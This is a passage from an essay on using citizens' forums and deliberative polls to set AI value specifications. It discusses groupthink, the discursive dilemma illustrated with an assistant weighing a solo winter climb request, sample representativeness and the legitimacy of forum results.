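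*The Role of Voting* (2019), by the practitioner group newDemocracy, objects to voting because it can cut discussion short and lead to groupthink, the habit of suppressing doubts to preserve harmony. The groupthink objection is almost the reverse of Fishkin's worry, since he sees voting as a protection against conformity. The voting groups' smaller gains in knowledge fit the claim that voting cuts discussion short, but those groups showed no sign of more groupthink.

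Grönlund and colleagues also looked at whether people felt comfortable in the minority. In 10 of the 12 groups, most members had started on the same side. Members of these majorities were no more likely than other participants to say that they had been able to present their views or that the others had shown respect. At the end of the day, participants who had written a statement were more satisfied with the Finnish government and with democracy than those who had not, but this difference had disappeared by February.

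These results suggest that writing a joint text does not always put strong pressure on people. They are weaker evidence about consensus conferences, because the researchers designed the statement procedure to avoid extreme pressure. The groups looked for facts and points of view that everyone could accept, but did not have to agree on whether to build the plant, so a member could oppose nuclear power throughout and still help write the statement. In a Danish panel trying to settle its recommendations overnight, the same person would have to persuade the others, give in or block agreement.

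The experiment also did not include a deliberative poll. Members of the voting groups voted in secret, but they knew that their group would make a collective decision, so the experiment compared two ways of deciding together. If expecting any group decision encourages people to conform, it would have affected both sets of groups equally, and the researchers would have found no difference.

The small number of participants is another limitation. With six groups on each side, the researchers could have detected a large difference but might easily have missed a small one, especially since people in the same group influence one another. They could not have detected an effect as small as the average homogenization in the 21 polls.

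### What a better test would need

The table sets the conditions of the four main studies side by side.

| | Colorado | 21 deliberative polls | Turku, 2012 | Turku, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group members** | Like-minded | Mixed | Like-minded or mixed | Mixed |
| **Balanced briefing** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Length of discussion** | About 15 minutes per issue | Usually a weekend | About 4 hours | 3 hours |
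| **Group's task** | Seek consensus | None | None | Secret vote or common statement |
| **Private opinions afterwards** | More extreme and more alike | Slightly more alike, slightly more moderate | Opponents of immigration less hostile, even in like-minded groups | Similar changes under both tasks |

The large difference between Colorado and the polls does not appear when a forum has mixed groups and a balanced briefing, as the 2006 experiment did. This should not be credited to either condition alone, but organisers can provide both whether the forum ends in a survey or a joint text. An organiser who wants a joint text has good reason to avoid the conditions in Colorado, but much less reason to think that the text itself will distort people's judgment.

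More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is not decisive. The University of Turku's *Information Produced by Citizens' Jury was Perceived as Reliable* describes a citizens' jury that wrote a joint statement for voters before a local referendum in a deeply divided Finnish community. In daily surveys, jury members said that the process was fair, the moderators were impartial and there was very little peer pressure. But there was no comparison jury that met without writing a statement, and people do not always notice when they are conforming, so a member who had sincerely adopted the group's opinion would report no pressure.

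A more informative experiment would assign people at random to mixed groups with the same briefing and moderators. Some groups would end with individual questionnaires only, some would vote in secret on a recommendation, and some would have to agree unanimously on a text that answered the main question. Everyone would fill in the same private questionnaire before and after this last stage. If unanimity distorts judgment, opinions in the groups that required it should converge more than in the others, without a matching gain in knowledge. Researchers would need far more than 12 groups to detect a modest effect, so the experiment would be expensive.

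Organisers of an ordinary forum can easily use part of this method. Most hand out questionnaires only at the beginning and the end, so a fall in disagreement could come from the experts, the discussion or the drafting. A consensus conference could add a private questionnaire after the panel has finished questioning the experts, and another when the text is ready the next morning. If opinions became much more alike overnight, the experts could not be the reason. The members might still have persuaded one another, but the organisers would know which hours to ask them about.

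## Can separate answers form a consistent set of principles?

Even a forum that discusses an issue carefully and without social pressure can end with contradictory results. Each participant may hold consistent views, yet majority votes on the separate questions can produce a set of answers that none of them would accept. This does little harm in a report on public opinion, but the principles in a value specification have to work together when a model applies them to a request.

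### Three people and a winter climb

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan a solo winter climb and doesn't want to tell anyone the route. Three forum members, Maya, Tom and Lena, consider whether the assistant should help. They agree that it should help if two statements are both true, and decline otherwise. One is that users should decide matters that affect only themselves. The other is that this climb affects only the user.

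Maya accepts both statements. Tom accepts the principle but points out that rescuers might have to risk their lives to find the climber. Lena thinks a rescue is too unlikely to count, but she rejects the principle because she wants an assistant to protect people from serious danger even when nobody else is at risk.

| | Users should decide matters that affect only themselves | The climb affects only the user | The assistant should help |
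|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority accepts both reasons for helping but votes against helping. This is a discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

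The contradiction arises because a different group of people makes up each majority. Maya and Tom accept the principle, Maya and Lena accept the factual claim, and only Maya accepts both. The same can happen in a forum of any size. If 60 percent of participants accept each statement, the share who accept both can range from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how many reject both. When the two statements have equal support, a majority for both is guaranteed only if more than 75 percent accept each.

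### Why a better voting rule does not help

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They assume that each member takes a side on every question, and that the member's judgments are consistent and include everything that follows logically from them. They then look for a procedure that meets three conditions and gives the group judgments with these same properties.

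- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
- **Anonymity:** it gives everyone's views equal weight, so the result stays the same if two people swap views.
- **Systematicity:** it treats all statements alike. The group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same pattern of support always leads to the same verdict.

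No such procedure exists for a group of two or more people who have to judge two independent statements and whether both are true.

The climbing example contains most of the proof. Three statements have exactly two supporters each: that users should decide matters that affect only themselves, that the climb affects only the user, and that the assistant should decline. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to say that the assistant should help, which implies the first two statements, but the group has not accepted them.

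List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of people whose views cancel out. In an even-numbered group, members may split evenly over a statement. A rule that counts supporters must then accept both the statement and its opposite, or neither.

The theorem shows that no procedure of this kind can rule out contradictions, but not how often they occur. List and Pettit also concede that systematicity is a demanding condition. A group could reasonably use one method to settle its principles and another to settle what follows from them.

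### Ways out and what they cost

One way to do this is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The assistant would then help with the climb, although two of the three members think it should not. List and Pettit describe a more extreme case, in which the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different claim, so every claim passes by two votes to one. A vote on the premises therefore commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

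The members could instead vote only on the conclusion, and the assistant would decline. This respects the majority's verdict but leaves the group without a principle for the next request. Tom and Lena both want the assistant to decline, but for different reasons. If the climber could make sure that no rescue team would set out, Tom would change his vote and Lena would not. A specification written this way would be a list of verdicts, and the developer would have to guess how to extend it to new cases.

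More generally, a group can decide which questions have priority, vote on those, and derive the other answers. Voting on the premises is one version of this. The group could instead prioritize the principle and the verdict. It would then accept that users should decide matters that affect only themselves and that the assistant should decline, and it would infer that the climb must affect other people, overruling Maya and Lena on the facts.

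People often disagree about which questions should come first. One person is surest of a general principle and accepts whatever it implies, while another is surest that a particular answer would be wrong and revises the principle to fit. List and Pettit find nothing in the statements themselves that marks some of them as premises. In the climbing example, the order in which questions are given priority decides the result, so whoever chooses that order has more power than any voter.

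A high enough voting threshold also prevents contradictions. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on *k* linked questions, its accepted statements will be consistent as long as each has the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. With three questions, for example, fewer than a third of the members oppose each accepted statement. Even if the dissenters are all different people, at least one member accepts every statement, and because that member's views are consistent, the statements are too. With ten questions, the threshold rises to more than 90 percent. The 80 percent that newDemocracy usually requires is enough for up to four linked questions.

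The drawback is that the group would adopt no position on any of the statements about the climb, because none has more than two-thirds support.

List and Pettit also consider giving someone the authority to resolve contradictions, subject to appeal, as company directors often do. An AI developer that receives contradictory majorities will have this role unless the forum has agreed in advance on how to resolve them.

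Finally, a change in the members' views may remove the inconsistency. Suppose Tom convinces Lena that rescuers would be in danger, but she still rejects the principle. Maya then accepts all the statements in the table, Tom accepts only the principle, and Lena accepts none, so the three can be ordered from most permissive to most protective. The majority's answers match those of Tom, who is in the middle, so they are consistent. This works for any odd number of people who can be ordered so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it.

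Discussion might bring people's views into line like this. But List noted in *Two Concepts of Agreement* (2002) that no empirical research had tested whether it does.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Researchers have tested a similar idea for rankings, which have their own paradox. Suppose the assistant has another option, which is to help the climber but add a safety warning. Lena ranks this option last because she thinks a routine warning gives climbers false confidence.

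| Rank | Maya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help | Help with a warning | Decline |
| 2 | Help with a warning | Decline | Help |
| 3 | Decline | Help | Help with a warning |

Maya and Lena prefer plain help to help with a warning. Maya and Tom prefer a warning to declining, and Tom and Lena prefer declining to plain help. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered such majority cycles in the eighteenth century. If the group votes on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a chair who sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

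Suppose an expert persuades Lena that warnings work, and she moves help with a warning up to second place. That option then beats each of the others by two votes to one, although the three members still have different favourites. Their preferences are now single-peaked. That is, the options can be arranged in one order, here from plain help to declining, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences cannot form a cycle if everyone's preferences fit one order in this way. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite wins.

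The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles and related paradoxes undermine the idea of a "will of the people". Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue instead that the paradoxes show that democracy needs deliberation, because discussion can help create the conditions in which votes produce a meaningful result.

List describes how this could work in three steps. Participants first settle on what the choice is mainly about, then agree on where each option stands, and finally each choose the position they like best. In a discussion about electricity, for example, they might decide that the main conflict is between low cost and a clean environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind power is cleaner but more expensive, and natural gas is in between. Someone who cares most about the environment would then rank wind first,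 gas second and coal third. Participants can take all three steps without agreeing on which power source to use.

### What the deliberative polls show

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with data from nine deliberative polls. Fishkin was again one of the researchers. Participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, before and after deliberation. For each issue, the researchers found the order of options that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings, and calculated that share.

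| Issue | Number of options | Share fitting one order, before | Share fitting one order, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies in Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Goals for electricity supply in Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| Future of New Haven airport | 3 | 77% | 81% |
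| Australia's head of state | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 65% | 65% |

Across all 13 issues, the share rose by ten percentage points on average. It rose on all ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but on average it did not rise on the three prominent ones, which are at the bottom of the table. The researchers suggest that people had already discussed the prominent issues enough to form a common picture. Those issues also had only three options each, which makes a high share more likely by chance, but the pattern remained after a rough correction for this.

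More rankings can fit one order even when fewer people agree on the best option. In one Texas poll, the share of rankings that fitted one order rose from 37 to 50 percent after deliberation. The most popular policy had been the first choice of 72 percent of those who answered before deliberation, but afterwards no policy was the first choice of more than 35 percent. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues.

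Participants might also have copied rankings from politicians they trusted. To test this, List and colleagues compared participants who knew more at the end with those who knew less. On every issue for which the researchers had enough factual questions, the better informed moved towards a common order. They moved by 15 points on average, compared with five points for the others. Learning therefore seems to explain part of the change. An experiment within the New Haven poll supports this. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and in each half, most or all of the rise on taxes came while it was discussing them.

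The practical benefit is harder to see, because on all 13 issues one option already beat or tied with every other option before deliberation, so there was no cycle to remove. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, a later review by List (2017), cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare even without deliberation. Cycles are most likely when every possible ranking is equally likely, and even a slight tilt towards some rankings can make a cycle very unlikely in a large electorate. Such a tilt gives a drafting panel of 14 people less protection against cycles.

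Many issues also have more than one important dimension. List reports this as a common objection, made for example by Aldred (2004) in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*. List replies that weaker patterns can also prevent cycles. For instance, it is enough that every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last. Still, the objection matters for an AI model's values. Honesty, privacy, safety and freedom of choice do not lie on an obvious line, and the Texas goals, which mixed cost, jobs, reliability and the environment, had the lowest scores in the table.

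Orderly rankings don't prevent a discursive dilemma either. Suppose Tom and Lena both rank declining first, a warning second and plain help last. Their rankings and Maya's are then single-peaked, and declining wins without a cycle. But Tom and Lena may still disagree about the principle and about the rescuers exactly as in the first table. The polls are therefore good evidence that discussion can organise choices among options, but not that it makes a set of linked principles consistent.

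### Agreeing on the terms of a dispute

Opponents can share more than an order of options. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) calls agreement on the terms of a dispute "meta-consensus" and distinguishes three forms of it. People can recognise one another's values as legitimate while ranking them differently. They can accept that a belief is credible without sharing it. They can also agree on which options are acceptable and what the choice between them is about.

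Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options, from sealing the surface to closing the road. No juror was hostile to the rainforest or the local community, but many at first assumed that helping one meant harming the other. During the discussion, they came to doubt that the road helped the community much, and took more seriously the risk that any open road would attract development. They concluded that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it open in some form. With only two options left, a cycle was impossible. Seven jurors ended up favouring closure, though at the start no option had been the first choice of more than four.

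Agreement of this kind can exist even between people who reject each other's way of life. In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, to advise the state on HIV policy. The organisers did not select them at random, but chose them to represent the main interests and a mix of backgrounds. The activists saw HIV as a public health issue and the Christians saw it as a moral one. Neither side converted the other, but they agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views. Their recommendations included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still disliked the other's measure.

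Such agreement makes a decision easier, but manipulation can also produce it. Before the Australian poll in the table, campaigners had attacked the plan for a president appointed by parliament as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer think this slogan may explain why so many participants already ranked the options along a common line. After the weekend, the best-fitting order changed to one that ran from republic to monarchy. A high score before deliberation may therefore reflect a successful campaign, and a fall afterwards may mean that people have started to think for themselves.

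A forum can find this kind of agreement without writing a joint text. It can use a confidential questionnaire to ask people whether they consider an opposing value legitimate, which options they could accept, and what they think the choice is about. An AI developer might learn that most participants disagree with Lena but think any rule should address her concern for the climber's safety.

### Does writing one text secure consistency?

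A group that votes on its principles line by line can end up with an inconsistent set, just as a survey can, although defenders of joint drafting could argue that people writing together would notice a contradiction and remove it. List gives an example with three proposals: a new petrol tax, the closure of a subsidised commuter railway, and tax relief for commuters. Everyone agrees that commuters should get relief if, and only if, the other two proposals both pass. Majorities then approve the petrol tax and the closure but reject the relief, which breaks the rule that everyone accepts.

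Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes for lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit which answers are consistent. A citizens' assembly that adopts recommendations over several weekends could face a similar problem, especially if different people miss different meetings.

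Drafting has an advantage once someone spots the contradiction, because the group can change the wording of its principles as well as its votes. In the climbing example, Lena might propose that users should decide matters that affect only themselves unless their lives are in serious danger. If Tom accepts the exception, a majority can support both the principle and the decision to decline. But the new principle also covers other requests, such as one for advice on extreme fasting, so the group may need to check whether it likes those results too.

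A unanimous text offers more protection against inconsistency. If every member sincerely accepts every sentence, and at least one member's views are consistent, then the text is consistent too. But it may give very little guidance. At the start, Maya, Tom and Lena agreed only that the assistant should help if both statements were true and decline otherwise. That rule is consistent, but it does not settle what the assistant should do about the climb. Consistency is also no longer guaranteed if members accept sentences they can live with but do not believe.

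The group might avoid the problem by writing that the assistant should "respect users' choices while taking serious risks into account". All three members could sign this, but Maya would expect the assistant to help, and Tom and Lena would expect it to decline.

Sunstein defends agreements that leave questions open. He calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people support the same decision without settling on a common reason for it. Dryzek and Niemeyer find an example in the debate about the Bloomfield Track. Some people wanted to keep the road because it served the local community, others because they thought tourism would increase public concern for the rainforest. The two groups could recommend the same policy without either persuading the other. Dryzek and Niemeyer say mediators report that such agreements can last.

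But if evidence showed that tourists were damaging the rainforest, the second group would have a reason to close the road and the first would not. An agreement without shared reasons is therefore safest for a single decision in stable circumstances. A value specification has to guide a model through requests that nobody has foreseen, so the missing reasons matter more.

Agreement on vague wording also differs from the agreement about the road. The road's supporters had different reasons but agreed on what the government should do, while people who sign a vague sentence may disagree about what the model should do. Vagueness can still be useful if the group intends to leave a decision to the developer, but then the group should state that in the text.

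### Finding the contradictions

A deliberative poll can reveal contradictory majorities only if its questionnaire covers both the principles and the cases they apply to. Separate percentages are not enough, because two statements can each have 60 percent support while only 20 percent of respondents accept both. Organisers could also publish how many people accept both statements and what those people think about the case. To find cycles in majority preferences, they would need respondents' complete rankings, not just their first choices.

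When the final survey reveals a contradiction, the participants have usually gone home. Organisers could analyse a trial questionnaire during the weekend, show participants the conflict, and ask them confidentially whether they would rather change the principle, the factual claim or the verdict. Their answers might conflict again, but the developer would learn which of these they were most willing to change.

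In a joint text, readers can see how the group resolved a conflict, but not which majorities it overruled or whether members understand the wording in the same way. Before the last drafting session, organisers could give each member a few realistic requests and ask them privately what the draft tells the model to do. If half think the model should help the climber and half think it should decline, the group can still rewrite the sentence.

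## How far can the result be attributed to the wider public?

Whoever commissions a forum will want its result to represent more people than took part. An AI developer might announce that "the public" wants its model to decline to plan a solo winter climb, although very few members of the public attended the forum.

The announcement could be an estimate that most people would reach the same conclusion if they had the same briefing, experts and time, or a claim that people who were absent should accept the conclusion. Good evidence for the estimate does not settle whether the claim is right. Suppose researchers knew for certain that 60 percent of an informed public would support charging drivers to enter the city centre. A driver who would have been among the other 40 percent could believe the figure and still ask why it gives her a reason to pay.

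### How large a sample the estimate needs

The estimate depends on participants representing the population and deliberating under good conditions, as Fishkin and Mansbridge note in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (2017).

Even a random sample can differ from the population by chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the population that holds an opinion and *n* is the sample size. About 95 of every 100 samples will give a result within this distance of the true share. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5), and for a panel of 14 that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25/14), or about 26 percentage points.

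| Participants | Margin of error | Likely results if the public is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 points | 24% to 76% |
| 150 | 8 points | 42% to 58% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 45.6% to 54.4% |

Most forums are closer in size to the Danish panel than to a large deliberative poll. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median of 40 participants per forum in the OECD's database, and three-quarters of the forums had fewer than 78. Spada and Peixoto promote such forums but want organisers to stop claiming that the participants represent the population. If 60 percent of the public supports a policy, a random sample of 40 could easily show anything from 45 to 75 percent support. A majority view among the public could therefore be a minority view in the forum before deliberation begins.

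### What discussion does to the margin

The formula assumes that people's answers are independent. That is reasonable for an ordinary poll, where respondents never meet, and for the questionnaire people answer before a deliberative poll. By the time they answer it again, they have spent a weekend in small groups. If one member explains that she drives her mother to hospital every week, only the nine others in her group hear her. Their answers may then shift together, and ten similar answers influenced by one story provide less information than ten independent ones.

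Statisticians measure how similar answers are within groups with the intraclass correlation, *r*, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups. Random assignment should keep it near zero at the start. It rises if the groups then move in different directions, as they did in the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed.

For groups of *m* people, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent respondents. With groups of ten and an *r* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so 500 participants are equivalent to about 345 independent respondents, and the margin of error grows from 4.4 to 5.3 percentage points. If everyone in a group ended up giving the same answer, *r* would be 1, and the 500 participants in 50 groups would be equivalent to only 50 independent respondents.

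The value of 0.05 is an illustration, but the organisers of a survey can calculate the real one from the final questionnaires because they know who sat in which group. They cannot calculate it from a joint text, which matters most when a panel is unanimous. If only half the public would agree with a statement, the chance that 14 randomly chosen people would all agree with it separately is one in 16,384, so their agreement would be strong evidence that a large majority of the public would agree too. But panellists who spend a night working on one text do not reach agreement separately, and another panel of 14 might have agreed just as firmly on something else.

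All the groups in a forum of 500 also hear the same experts, so one brilliant speaker could move the whole sample. The design effect doesn't capture such shared influences, because it only measures differences between groups at the same event. Spada and Peixoto compare an entire forum to a single treated group in an experiment. To find out what an informed public would typically decide, researchers would have to run the same forum several times with different people and average the results.

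Averaging results across forums is fairly easy when participants rank a fixed list of options, as in some deliberative polls, but much harder when each forum writes its own proposals. If one assembly recommends a charge with a discount for night workers and another recommends free buses, the two can't be averaged. Organisers could still count how many panels make the same recommendation, but the count means little unless the panels work separately, which the American technology panels of 2008 did not.

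### Who accepts the invitation

Making a forum larger reduces chance error, but the forum will still lack people who were unlikely to come. Some are missing from organisers' lists, since electoral registers can leave out immigrants and homeless people, but far more refuse. Among 343 forums with usable figures, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 percent, with nine in ten below 11 percent.

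Organisers calculate this rate in different ways. For a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the selection pool. They could have reported a rate of 55 or 23 percent.

Refusals can bias the result if people's reasons for refusing are related to their views on the subject. People who avoid meetings, distrust politics or work at weekends may also have distinctive opinions. In *Representing and Being Represented in Turn* (Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on citizens' assemblies, the political scientist Christopher Achen reports that well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of places in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. The political theorist Hélène Landemore replies that quotas, payment and child care still make assemblies much more representative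 than elected parliaments. That is a good reason to prefer an assembly to a parliament, but the assembly's percentages may still misstate public opinion.

Organisers of a deliberative poll can at least compare the participants' opening answers with those of people who declined to come, but they cannot check whether people who did not attend would have changed their minds in the same way if they had.

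Many organisers try to correct for refusals with stratification, which means filling places in proportion to the size of each social group. Spada and Peixoto accept that this prevents freak results, such as an all-male panel, but deny that it makes a small panel representative. A panel would need 1,250 members (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2) to include one person from every combination of five age groups, five income levels, five levels of education, five regions and two genders. Even then, all the members would be the kind of people who accept such invitations.

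Pollsters can also weight the answers. If graduates make up half of a sample but only a quarter of the population, each graduate's answer counts half as much as it would without weighting. Organisers can do this with confidential questionnaires, although it fits poorly with Fishkin's principle that everyone's form should count the same. They cannot reweight a group recommendation that graduates have helped to word. Weighting also cannot supply an argument that no one made because the person who would have made it refused to come.

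As Spada and Peixoto point out, forum members may agree overwhelmingly because the people with the best counterarguments were absent, and no voting threshold can correct for that. A supermajority therefore can't be relied on to make up for a poor sample as it could in an ordinary poll, where 80 percent support would still leave a majority of the public in favour after an error of almost 30 points.

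### Perspectives instead of proportions

Defenders of small panels can reply that all these calculations test how well a panel measures the share of people who hold each opinion, which a consensus conference does not have to do. Its purpose can be to examine a problem from many sides and produce good reasons for a conclusion, and a good reason is just as good even if only 5 percent of the public would have thought of it.

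This aim requires fewer people. If a fraction *q* of the population holds a perspective, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes at least one person who holds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a panel of 14, that is 96 percent when one person in five holds the perspective, 77 percent when one in ten does, and 51 percent when one in twenty does. Organisers can improve these odds by choosing panellists for their variety, as the Danish Board of Technology did.

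The reply is reasonable, but it does not solve the recruitment problem. A perspective that makes people turn down invitations will be missing from panels of any size. A panel member who is the only one to hold a view also has to voice it and get the others to take it seriously, and pressure to conform can make this harder. Spada and Peixoto cite research suggesting that diverse groups can make better decisions, but they warn that this depends on the problem and on what counts as diversity.

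The reply also limits what anyone can say about the result. The Danish panel of 2003 gave reasons why economists should state their uncertainties publicly. A minister could use those reasons, but could not say that most Danes would attach the same conditions to environmental economics, even if they studied it for a week. Similarly, an AI developer that takes a rule from a small panel can defend it with the panel's reasons, but has no basis for writing that the public chose it.

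### Should people who were absent accept the result?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that even a perfect sample would have no authority over people outside it. She objects to letting forums make binding decisions that other citizens never get to ratify. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, uses deliberative polls as her main example because they have the best claim to mirror the population. In her view, people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under, so lawmakers owe them reasons they can accept.

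Lafont thinks that the two arguments supporters usually give for binding forums undermine each other. The first is that deliberation filters out ignorance and manipulation, and the second is that a random sample represents the people. If the quality of the decision is what matters, a group of specialists might decide better still, and a random sample would be unnecessary. The sample also stops representing public opinion as soon as participants learn things that other people don't know and change their minds. Participants are supposed to end up with different opinions from the public, since otherwise an ordinary poll would do, so it is odd to call their conclusion the voice of the people.

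Absent citizens do not have enough reason to trust the participants' conclusions just because the participants are ordinary people like them. Lafont grants that participants are less likely than politicians to have a hidden agenda, but a representative sample includes people with opposing values. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. On a contested question, a minority of participants will have studied the same evidence and rejected the majority's conclusion, and an absent citizen does not know which side she would have joined. She could find out by studying the arguments, but then she would be relying on her own judgement rather than the forum's.

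A survey makes this objection easy to raise because it shows the size of the informed minority. In the imaginary poll on the charge, 38 percent of participants still opposed it at the end, and an absent opponent could reasonably suppose that she would have been one of them. A unanimous text gives her no such figure and may make her believe, wrongly, that everyone who studies the question comes to agree. But it also gives her reasons that she can test against her own values, which is closer to what Lafont asks for. A survey could do the same only if its organisers published the participants' arguments along with the percentages.

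In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) answers with a 2011 Japanese poll. Participants' support for replacing the state pension system with individual investment accounts fell from 69 percent before deliberation to 29 percent after it. Fishkin says they did not want to bear the investment risk for their own retirement. Other citizens can consider that reason, so they need not defer blindly to the participants. The government also has to do something about pensions, and Fishkin thinks it should listen to the informed majority over the uninformed one. He compares this with a jury, whose vote after the trial is worth more than one taken before it.

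This is a strong argument for treating the result as advice, but it is weaker against a person who understands the risk and still wants an investment account, as 29 percent of the participants did. Fishkin calls a poll that leaves out most of the population a second-best solution. His first choice includes a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the whole electorate would be paid to deliberate in small groups.

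Citizens can take positions between accepting a forum's result blindly and endorsing it in full. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that complete agreement is unattainable and that people have many reasonable ways of taking account of one another's judgement. For instance, a citizen might follow a forum's advice on bus routes but insist on making up her own mind about abortion.

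Landemore is much more willing to give forums power. Her book *Open Democracy* argues for randomly selected assemblies that make laws, so that citizens take turns at representing and being represented. In the 2022 symposium, she says assemblies should be judged by whether they make better and more legitimate laws than elected politicians do. She expects their proposals to be closer to what the public wants and therefore easier for it to accept. She also thinks the system needs referendums, because a lottery leaves most people out at any given time. She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have since proposed a citizens' assembly on AI.

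Bech-Pedersen, in *On blind deference in Open Democracy*, doubts that the lottery can answer Lafont's objection. Approving a lottery, or having an equal chance of winning it, gives a citizen no control over what the winners decide. Referendums do give citizens some control, but then the assembly's authority depends on a vote open to everyone.

Landemore's argument suits forums that write proposals. Before voters could decide on survey results, someone would have to turn them into a draft law, and that person's choices would need justification too.

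Voters have often rejected assemblies' recommendations when given the chance. Policy Exchange (2025), a right-leaning British think tank, found in *Citizens' Assemblies: Less Accurate Than Tossing a Coin?* that when a popular vote followed an assembly, voters rejected its recommendation in 58 percent of cases. Achen points to British Columbia, where the assembly's electoral reform came close to passing in a first referendum but lost heavily in two later ones that received more publicity.

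Most voters did not accept the proposals, but few of them had studied the issue as the assembly members had, so these defeats do not refute the estimate of what an informed public would think. For the same reason, Ireland's votes to allow same-sex marriage and liberalise abortion do not confirm the estimate, even though the results matched the assemblies' recommendations. Achen notes that polls had already shown majorities for both changes.

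### Do the losers accept the result?

People who lose votes inside a forum seem to remain satisfied with it. In June 2023, about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, spent a weekend considering four possible reforms of local elections and voted on each by secret ballot. In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2025) found no link between how often people had lost and how satisfied they were with the assembly. Only two of the 101 people who answered the final survey were dissatisfied, and each had lost just one vote.

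However, the issues in Longueuil were not heated, and the participants were volunteers who knew that no authority had promised to act on their votes. They were also rating how the weekend assembly was run, and a person can approve of that and still reject the outcome.

Losing had a larger effect in a German experiment that asked people about the decision itself. In *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, Billen and Bernhard-Rump had 1,552 people join ten-day online discussions of either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol and then vote. Winners accepted the decision more readily than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views.

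People who never took part in an assembly seem to care most about the content of its recommendations. In 2022, an assembly of 100 people in Luxembourg made 56 recommendations on climate policy, most of them for stricter measures. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, asked 1,777 people outside the assembly about five of these, including higher carbon taxes. Agreement with a measure best predicted whether they would accept it. Those who disagreed were more accepting if they considered such assemblies fair, but this is only a correlation. It may arise because people who trust institutions in general are more willing both to approve of assemblies and to accept policies they dislike.

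*Scaling Up?* (Germann and colleagues, 2022) reports an Irish experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers presented people with political decisions that always went against their wishes, and varied whether a forum had deliberated first. People were more willing to accept the decision if a forum had deliberated, but only when its recommendation became law, not when parliament or the voters overruled it.

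None of these researchers compared a table of percentages with a joint text, so it is unclear which people on the losing side would accept more readily. But one American experiment suggests how organisers could make percentages more acceptable. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 people vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, then told them all that the decision had gone against them. About half saw only the outcome and a short justification. The rest first explored a chart of other people's predicted positions and could listen to those people describe the experiences behind their views.

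People who used the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better. Their willingness to abide by it rose only half as much, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. Their support for the policies did not measurably change. One participant said that knowing people's backgrounds helped explain their opinions, "but I still disagree".

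## What forums on AI have produced

Meta has consulted the public about AI through a series of deliberative polls, and five other companies joined it in 2025. A Swiss university organised an assembly on AI that same year, and another in Washington State sent 35 recommendations to its county council in 2026. The polls and assemblies covered some of the same topics, such as human control over AI systems, so it is possible to compare what a developer can learn from each.

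### Meta's early polls on chatbots

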